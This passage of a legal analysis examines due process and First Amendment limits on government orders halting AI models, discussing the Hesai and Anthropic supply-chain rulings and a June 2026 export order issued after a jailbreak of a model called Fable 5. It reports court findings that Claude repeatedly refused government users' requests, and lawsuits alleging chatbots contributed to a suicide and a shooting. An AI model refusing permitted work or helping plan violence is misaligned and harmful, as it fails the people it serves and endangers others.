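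Ninety days is therefore not an acceptable delay in every case. An agency that halts a model based only on its own reading of one company's test results has nothing comparable to the indictment in *Mallen*. Confirmation by an outside laboratory would bring the case closer to *Mallen*, or at least to the drug test in *Barry*. Delay may also do more harm in the AI market. A banker can return to the same job after three months, but several competitors may have overtaken a model that has been off that long.

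### Seeing the evidence and answering it

Much of the modern law on security decisions concerns what the government must disclose to the company. Ralls Corporation, owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. In 2012 President Obama cited national security and ordered Ralls to sell them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls had made submissions to officials, but without knowing what it needed to answer. The government could still keep its classified evidence secret.

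The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the use of classified evidence in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012). Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity that it accused of supporting terrorism. The court held that Treasury could do this without warning, because money can be moved quickly. But afterwards Treasury had to explain its reasons properly and consider ways to make the use of secret evidence less unfair, such as providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity won this point but still lost its due process claim, because the court thought better procedure would have made no difference.

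In January 2024 the Secretary of Defense put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Being listed excludes a company from certain federal contracts and funding. Hesai sued. In October the Secretary withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one, with additional reasons and evidence that Hesai had not seen. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. Judge Garcia explained that the Secretary should have given Hesai notice of the unclassified material and a meaningful chance to respond before making the decision final. The listing statute did not expressly require this, so the duty came from the Constitution alone.

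The government had argued that national security justified hearing from Hesai only after it had acted. The court accepted that national security could justify this but wanted a "particularized" explanation of the harm that earlier notice would do. It cited the closure of a Palestinian information office in the 1980s, when volatile foreign relations had justified quick action. The Secretary's fear that listed companies would hide their ties by moving assets into new entities was not enough. Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list for months, and the Secretary could not explain what more it would conceal after another warning.

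Hesai also did not have to prove what evidence it would have submitted or that the evidence would have changed the Secretary's mind. Because Hesai never had the chance to reply, the court could not assume that a reply would have made no difference. This rule is valuable to a developer, which may know only roughly why officials consider its model dangerous.

Hesai won but stayed on the list, because the court sent the case back to the Secretary and left the 2024 designation in place while he corrected the procedure. If a court treated a shutdown order the same way, the developer could win and its model would still stay off while the government corrected its procedure.

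### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Two rulings, one in August and one in September 2026, tested these principles on Anthropic, an American AI company. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under contract terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

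On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth both allowed the military up to six months to stop using Claude.

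The paperwork came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which each let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier from certain purchases. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. On the morning of 4 March, the day the notice arrived, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their contract talks, saying "I think we are very close here".

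Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. It challenged the § 3252 designation and the two public announcements in a district court in San Francisco. It challenged the § 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that could review it.

### The August ruling: an error that Anthropic could have corrected

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, including its claim that the government had retaliated against its speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also found a violation of due process. The stigma-plus test was easy to meet because Hegseth had officially called the company an adversary and taken away its right to compete for government work. Lin relied on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier.

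She then examined the risk of error. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's technical evidence, which the government did not contradict, showed that it could do neither. A model on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to use it. Anthropic could have explained this before the designation if someone had asked.

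The government's fallback argument was that a future model might contain hidden flaws. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model, so there was plenty of time for a hearing. She accepted that officials can sometimes exclude a supplier without warning, for example in a real emergency or when the target is a foreign entity with no due process rights. But a general reference to national security was not enough to justify doing this to a domestic company with substantial federal business. The government had also put its entire record on the court's public docket, which made it hard to argue that secrecy had prevented earlier disclosure.

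Anthropic had known for weeks that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but Lin did not count that as notice, because the company learned the factual basis for calling it a security risk only during the lawsuit. Officials should not assume that arguing with a developer counts as giving it a hearing.

### The September ruling: notice afterwards was enough

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it.

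Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision. An agency head may postpone both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable afterwards. The D.C. Circuit called the meaning of this exception a novel and difficult question when it refused in April to pause the exclusion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, describes the September decision as upholding an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds.

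The process for contesting the designation was slow. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, about three months after Anthropic received notice. That is roughly the longest wait the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*, where a grand jury had already considered the evidence.

The majority also gave the Pentagon wide latitude in judging the risk. It found "ample support" for the exclusion because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had refused some government users' requests more than once. A recent dispute over Claude's use in a military operation had also left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports the court's view that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.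 Katsas and Rao had signalled this view in May, when they questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. The definition covers the risk that anyone may sabotage a product, maliciously add to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to spy on or disrupt its use. Alongside sabotage and malice, "otherwise manipulate" suggests someone acting secretly against the customer, but on its own the phrase might include a supplier that openly trains its product to refuse certain tasks. At the hearing in May, Henderson said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach",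 according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse. Morse expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The September ruling stands until the full court takes the case.

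### How far the two rulings conflict

The rulings can formally coexist because they concern different statutes and neither court has to follow the other. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", whereas § 4713 covers "any person", which made it easier to apply to an American company with no hostile foreign ties. Judge Lin also had to consider the President's order and Hegseth's ban on all dealings with military contractors, neither of which gave Anthropic any procedure within the government, beforehand or afterwards. Both were much harder to defend than an exclusion with a right to seek reconsideration.

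The courts disagree about the facts that matter most for a hearing. Judge Lin found that there was no urgency and that a short reply would have corrected a technical mistake. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, so evidence that the company cannot access a deployed model would not have settled the majority's concern. Anthropic has less to correct if the concern is what a model will refuse to do, rather than secret remote control. It could still have explained which refusals came from a commercial version of Claude and which restrictions applied to the military's version. Lin noted that an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version.

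September's decision is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which another panel of the same court had issued five weeks earlier. In the D.C. Circuit, one panel cannot overrule another, so *Hesai* remains binding there. The two decisions could be reconciled by treating an official finding of urgency under § 4713 as the specific reason that the Pentagon had failed to give for Hesai, but only if the finding explains why a few days' notice would have been dangerous. The Pentagon was willing to keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggests that it could have waited a week for Anthropic's reply. The full court may have to decide whether Congress, by creating an urgency exception, also lowered what the Constitution requires.

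*Hesai* is the safer guide for drafting a shutdown order, because an order that meets its standard should survive under either ruling. An order modelled on the September case would depend on a divided decision that the full court may still reconsider.

### Applying the tests to the June 2026 order

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was more urgent than the Pentagon's exclusion, at least given what officials believed at the time, because the public could already use Fable and exploit the jailbreak. A court would probably not have required officials to leave Fable online for a week while lawyers exchanged documents.

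The government also spoke to Anthropic before sending the letter. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a brief oral exchange as a first hearing if the person hears the evidence, can respond, and gets a fuller hearing later. It did so for a public employee facing dismissal in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). The government would say that its three calls with Dario Amodei served the same purpose, since he used them to argue that the jailbreak was narrow.

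Anthropic would answer that it received only verbal evidence and had almost no time to check it. When it ran tests, it found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. This looks much like the technical error in the August case, although officials might still have considered Fable too dangerous after seeing the results. Under *Ralls* and *Hesai*, the government should have handed over its unclassified findings unless it could explain how doing so would cause harm. Sending Amazon's report to the company that had to fix the problem would hardly have helped an attacker. Even a few hours with the report would have made the Friday calls a more serious hearing.

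The government's position is weaker after the first weekend. Lutnick's letter contained no reasons. The export regulations allow an appeal within the Commerce Department but set no deadline for deciding it, which was the defect in *Barry*. The talks that began on 15 June gave Anthropic a chance to be heard, but nobody had to give it a decision by a set date, and the people it was trying to persuade worked for the department that had issued the order. The controls lasted 18 days, three days longer than Barchi's suspension.

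A due process claim against the 12 June shutdown itself would therefore be fairly weak. A claim over the lack of written reasons and of a prompt, independent review would be stronger, and would have grown stronger if the controls had lasted into July. Export law might justify less process for restrictions on foreign customers' access than for restrictions on the rest of Anthropic's business, but the letter did not distinguish between the two.

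### Suspension compared with deletion

A developer loses money and customers when its model is wrongly suspended, but a later hearing can at least restore the model. Officials can therefore reasonably suspend first, provided that review follows quickly. A sound order would state the danger as precisely as secrecy allows, attach the unclassified evidence, and invite a written reply within a day or two. It would also promise a hearing before someone who had not made the original decision, and expire on a fixed date unless that person renewed it. With these safeguards, officials could still switch off a dangerous model within the hour.

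Deletion changes the *Mathews* calculation because a later hearing cannot bring back the same weights. The government could point out that Chicago destroyed poultry without a prior hearing. But rotten poultry is worthless, whereas a model with a dangerous capability may also be the developer's most valuable asset and have thousands of harmless uses. The owner in 1908 could also sue the inspectors personally. Federal officials today have far more protection from such suits, and the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many wrongs, excludes harm from discretionary policy decisions.

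The Supreme Court's practical worry in 1908 was what would happen to the food during the hearing. Officials have better options with model weights, because they can take the model offline, encrypt the copies and have a court or an independent custodian hold the keys. That removes most of the urgency, so it is hard to justify deleting the weights before the developer has seen the evidence and had time to ask a judge for a stay. There might be an exception if officials could not secure the copies, for instance because thieves already controlled the servers and were transferring the files. Even then, officials would need to explain why they could not disconnect the machines.

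An order to hand over weights falls between the two. The developer still has its model, but officials cannot make a recipient forget what it has learned from a copy. If officials want to inspect the model urgently, they can do so on the developer's computers while the dispute over a transfer continues.

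## Free-speech objections: when halting a model is a prior restraint

A shutdown order can violate the First Amendment by restraining speech, even if it has a clear statutory basis and follows a fair hearing. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid, so this could be a developer's most powerful objection. But people also use models to write software, run businesses and break into computers, and the Supreme Court has not decided how far the First Amendment protects a product with such varied uses.

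The outcome often depends on how strictly a court examines the order. Ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis, which the government can nearly always supply. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that burden speech regardless of its content, so the government must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules that single out speech for its content. Under that test, which the government usually fails, it must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would do so.

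### Weights and code

The closest cases on code come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. The panel added that much software is not expressive, and it did not decide whether object code deserves the same protection.

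Mark and Scher caution that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The case involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny and to consider what the programs could do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any ideas it conveyed.

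Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Nobody writes the weights, and a reader can learn little from billions of numbers until a computer runs them, so the weights are more like object code than like Snuffle's source code. A developer could answer that researchers study published weights to learn how models work. It could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the sharing of pharmacy sales data as speech.

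That answer helps a university that wants to release an open-weight model, but it is little help to a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because such a company communicates nothing through the weights themselves.

### The developer's design choices

Developers decide how a model should answer and train it to do so. The best support for treating those decisions as speech is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back for further analysis, but the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wondered whether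 anyone makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

A developer that publishes written principles for its model and trains the model to follow them has a decent free-speech argument under *Moody*. The argument is much weaker against an order prompted by a jailbreak. Anthropic had tried to stop Fable from helping with hacking, so the June 2026 order targeted output that contradicted the company's own editorial choices.

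Lower courts have not settled the matter. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises an August decision in San Jose that treated blocking speech as protected but recommending speech as unprotected. In April, Elon Musk's xAI challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it would have to re-engineer its model's answers to suit the state's preferred viewpoints. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), both sides then asked the court to suspend enforcement while the state reconsidered the law, and the court agreed without ruling on xAI's argument.

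Governments can more easily defend laws that only require developers to publish plain facts about their products, because courts review such requirements fairly leniently. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to post a summary of their training data. xAI sued over that law too, but in March 2026 a federal district court concluded that it probably did not violate the First Amendment. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes, the court treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model.

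Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries and warns that many other disclosure laws would be in danger if courts accepted xAI's theory. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, where, as Lawfare explains, the result may depend on the level of scrutiny. For now, officials have a stronger legal basis for demanding test results or safety warnings than for demanding that a model give different answers.

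### The model's answers

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its characters and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the words were speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

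In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and warns that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what answers AI may give. Mark and Scher take the narrower view that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create but gives the model no rights of its own. Someone who drafts a political pamphlet with Claude exercises the same right as someone who types it unaided. Courts could adopt this narrower position without much difficulty.

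Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology may produce the first major appeals ruling on AI output. The law allows fines of up to $500,000 each time a company lets someone use its service to make a realistic nude image of a real person. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes the law as a ban on tools. xAI replies that the First Amendment protects the tools as well (Stan, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*). Because the ban depends on what the resulting image shows, calling the product a tool does not settle the First Amendment question.

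On 4 September, the district court refused to block Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss the merits of the speech claim (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). About a month later, the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

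The law also makes companies liable whether or not they knew what a user was doing. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected liability for booksellers who stocked obscene books without knowing their contents, but a company whose own model makes the image is more directly involved than a bookseller.

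Even if a model's answers are speech, the government can punish some of them, such as fraud or child sexual abuse images, and people can sue for harm. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. A damages award in such a case concerns particular answers that a model has already given, whereas a shutdown stops millions of future answers, nearly all of them harmless.

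### The user's interest in receiving answers

The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to provide it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, although she had not accepted that the chatbot's output was speech. If a court does accept that a model's output is speech, the developer can rely on its customers' right to receive it without having to prove that the developer itself speaks through the model.

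This argument would have had limited force against the June 2026 order as written. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans and foreigners living in the United States do have them, but the letter did not bar Americans. Harvard Law Review adds that the export rules' exception for widely disseminated software already recognises the interest in free access to information.

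### The presumption against prior restraints

The modern rule against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's newspaper accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, and a prosecutor got a court to shut the paper down under a nuisance law. The Supreme Court reversed the order by five votes to four. Officials who thought Near had lied could sue him for libel, but they could not stop the next issue. The Court said the government could still block publication in exceptional cases, such as when a newspaper planned to print the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

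Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher treat this as the standard that a scheme for classifying AI research would have to meet. Several justices also counted it against the government that Congress had not authorised the injunction, so a weak statutory basis can undermine the government's defence to a free-speech claim as well as its authority to issue the order.

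The government won a prior restraint in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), which blocked a magazine article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied largely on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that no one could build a bomb from the article alone, but he thought it might help another country build one sooner, and he feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were about past events, and relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly let the government ask for an injunction.

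Warren's order lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The order is therefore weak support for a shutdown order, though it is the best available example of a court restraining technical information because of what readers might do with it. A government trying to stop the release of weights that could guide someone through making a pathogen would rely on it heavily. It would help the government less in defending a full shutdown, because Warren restrained only the secret technical details and the magazine could print everything else.

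### Freedman and licensing schemes

A licensing rule can be a prior restraint even if the agency would eventually approve almost everyone. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme and required three safeguards for censorship of this kind:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the expression is unprotected.
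2. Any restraint before a judge rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing position.
3. The court must decide promptly.

The *Bernstein* panel applied these safeguards to export regulations that the Commerce Department then administered, and found that the regulations failed *Freedman*. Officials had 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Internal appeals had no firm time limit, and an applicant could not get a court to review a refusal. Anthropic could have made much the same complaint in June 2026, when it faced a licence requirement, an internal appeal with no deadline and a statute that bars ordinary judicial review.

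The government would first deny that *Freedman* applied. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for park permits, because officials granted the permits without considering what anyone planned to say. An agency that tested models only for their ability to break into computers could argue that the same reasoning applied to it. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a well-designed approval scheme for roughly these reasons. The scheme would still need clear criteria, since the Court has long objected to licensing laws that let officials refuse permission for any reason they like.

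A cautious drafter would include the safeguards anyway. A statute could let the agency suspend a model for a few days, require it to file its evidence in court within that time, and end the suspension unless a judge extended it. The AI Kill Switch Act instead leaves it to the developer to challenge the order.

### Closing a business and destroying its stock

In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a sheriff's deputy found prostitution at an adult bookshop near Buffalo. New York law allowed a court to close such premises for a year. The owner argued that closing a bookshop restrains speech, but the Supreme Court did not apply First Amendment scrutiny because prostitution was not expression, the law covered every kind of building, and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the case would be different if officials had used the law as a pretext to get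 rid of the books.

Under *Arcara*, a court would probably reject a free-speech challenge to an order that shuts down a data centre because of a fire hazard, or an AI agent because it has been moving money out of customers' accounts. *Arcara* is harder to apply when the danger lies in the text a model gives its users. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that a ban on helping terrorist groups regulated conduct. The Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny because the plaintiffs wanted to help by teaching and advising, but the government still won.

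A government that wanted to delete weights could cite *Alexander v. United States* (1993). A jury convicted Ferris Alexander, who owned a chain of adult shops and cinemas, of racketeering based on a handful of obscene magazines and videotapes. He forfeited his businesses, and the government destroyed their stock, including material that no court had found obscene. The Supreme Court held that the forfeiture was punishment for past crimes rather than a prior restraint, because Alexander remained free to open another shop with other money.

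Alexander lost his property only after a full criminal trial, which an administrative order to delete a model would not require. In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the Court had refused to let officials seize a bookshop's entire stock before trial on probable cause alone. *Alexander* also does not cover an order that forbids a developer to train a replacement.

### TikTok v. Garland

The government's most useful recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that prohibited app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. The app had 170 million American users when the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, two days before the deadline.

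The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried that China could obtain the data TikTok collected about its users, a concern unrelated to the content of the videos. The justices considered preventing this important and deferred to the government's prediction of the risk. They also thought the law was reasonably narrow, since TikTok could keep operating with the same videos under a new owner.

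The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not rely on that concern, which relates more to content. Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of the Court's decision not to rely on it, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

*TikTok* shows that the government can block a widely used service on national security grounds without facing strict scrutiny. But a shutdown order against an American developer would be harder to defend. The Court emphasised TikTok's foreign control and warned that its ruling was narrow. Congress passed the TikTok law after years of hearings and negotiations, while Lutnick acted in about a day. ByteDance also knew what it had to do to keep TikTok running, and an AI developer should likewise know what it must fix to get its model back.

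### Retaliation is a separate claim

A developer can bring a retaliation claim by showing that officials punished it for something it said, without having to persuade a court that its model is speech.

In its August ruling on the supply-chain designation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a three-part test. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could then escape liability by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

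The Pentagon argued that the dispute was only about contract terms. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, because Dario Amodei had argued in public about the military's use of AI, which was a matter of general concern. The government did not contest that its measures would deter others. The remaining question was motive, and much of the evidence came from officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the Pentagon's memo attributed the increased risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

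The government claimed it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin pointed out that Claude's usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a high-level security clearance. Officials raised no supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public.

Courts give the government more freedom when it manages its own employees and contractors, under a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin refused to apply the test because the measures went far beyond ending a contract, and she found that the government would lose under it anyway. She contrasted this case with an earlier Ninth Circuit case in which officials had made a few hostile remarks about unions but had a genuine security reason for their order.

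Lin did not decide Anthropic's separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. Her ruling therefore protects what the company said about its model but leaves open whether training Claude to refuse certain tasks is speech.

A retaliation claim against the June 2026 order would be weaker. Just Security found it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic and noted speculation about a link with the designation. Anthropic's tests of less capable models would help it argue that officials had treated it differently. But officials acted a day after Amazon's warning, and Lutnick's letter contained no hostile language about the company. Unless internal messages showed another motive, a court would probably accept that officials would have sent the letter anyway.

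### Dangerous capabilities and disfavoured answers

Suppose the government takes a model offline because tests show it can break into hospital computers without help. The reason has nothing to do with opinions or ideas, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most. The government should win if its evidence is sound and no narrower measure would work in time.

Now suppose officials take the same model offline because they think its answers about the President are biased. This is viewpoint discrimination, the kind of speech restriction courts tolerate least, and the order would almost certainly fail. A judge could rely on users' right to receive the answers, without deciding whether the answers are also the developer's speech. The government has more freedom as a customer. An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards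 of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", but an agency's refusal to buy a model leaves everyone else free to use it.

Cases are difficult when the model's answer is itself the danger, such as step-by-step instructions for growing a pathogen. An order against those instructions restricts information because of its content, so the government should expect something close to strict scrutiny. The government could still win, as it did in *Humanitarian Law Project*, if the order covered only detailed instructions that would give an attacker real help. If the order extended to all biology questions, it would also restrict teachers and doctors, and the government would have to explain why a filter could not block only the dangerous instructions.

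The scope of an order is also evidence of its purpose. Officials worried about hacking have little reason to keep a model's spreadsheet functions offline once the developer can block the attacks. In June 2026, officials could at first defend a ban on every use of Fable by saying that no reliable filter existed. After Anthropic trained one, continuing the ban would have been much harder to justify.

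## Getting a court to review or pause the order

Even a developer with a good objection to a shutdown order needs a cause of action (a legal basis for suing), standing (a personal stake in the outcome) and a court that can hear the case. Since a full case can take many months, the developer will usually also ask the court to pause the order in the meantime. The June 2026 order was unusually hard to challenge because Congress has exempted export controls from the statute that companies normally use to sue federal agencies.

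### Ordinary review and the export-control exemption

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), anyone harmed by a final agency action can sue, usually in a district court. The judge can set the action aside if the agency exceeded its statutory powers, violated the Constitution, skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. An order that takes a model offline would almost certainly count as final, since it has immediate legal consequences. The developer could normally sue without first appealing within the agency, unless a statute requires that appeal, or an agency rule requires it and suspends the order while the appeal is pending.

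50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's judicial review provisions, so a developer cannot use the APA to argue that Commerce overlooked evidence or restricted more than it needed to. The exemption also weakens the main statutory objection to the June order, that remote use of a model is not an export. *Loper Bright* requires judges to find a statute's best reading themselves, but the Court was interpreting the APA. Outside the APA, a developer has to show a much more obvious error.

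The exemption depends on which statute officials use. Congress has not exempted IEEPA, the emergency-powers law in the tariff case, from the APA, so a company could bring an ordinary APA challenge to an order that Commerce issues under IEEPA. If the President issues the order personally, the APA does not apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency.

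### Constitutional and ultra vires claims

In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. A statute let the agency's director dismiss any employee when he considered it advisable. The Supreme Court held that the employee could not use the APA to challenge the director's judgment, but could still bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them.

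Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims either, so a developer should still be able to argue that an export order denied it a fair hearing or restrained speech. But the developer cannot just present a statutory argument as a constitutional one. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over the closure of a naval shipyard, the Court rejected the idea that an official who exceeds a statute automatically violates the Constitution.

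That leaves the ultra vires claim. According to Lawfare's analysis of one of the Pentagon's supply-chain statutes, a bar on reviewing actions "under such authority" does not protect actions that the statute never authorised. A developer could make the same argument about an export order. But courts require an extreme error, because applying that reasoning to every legal mistake would leave the bar with very little effect.

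The Supreme Court made the test even stricter in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a landowning company wanted to overturn a federal licence to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. They had not become parties to the agency's licensing proceeding, so they could not use the ordinary route to court, and the justices ruled 6–3 that they could not bring an ultra vires claim instead. The Court said such claims rarely succeed, because the challenger must show that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The claim is also unavailable if the challenger has another adequate route to court, or if a statutory review scheme rules out all other forms of review.

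Section 4821 does not seem to rule out ultra vires claims altogether, though the government might argue that it does. The section only makes parts of the APA inapplicable, and the D.C. Circuit has considered ultra vires claims against export controls. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx objected that Commerce was holding it liable for customers' illegal exports that it did not know about. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Congress had not authorised export restrictions over human rights abuses. Both companies lost because the court found that Commerce had not violated any clear statutory limit.

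Commerce's broad reading of "export" would probably survive this test too, because no provision specifically forbids the department from controlling remote access. A developer would have a stronger argument under § 4817's own notice-and-comment requirement, because § 4821 removes only the APA's requirement. That argument might still fail against the June order, because Lutnick also relied on a separate regulation.

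A developer could instead keep its model running and challenge the order in court if prosecuted. The Act allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, so few executives would try this.

### The tests for a temporary pause

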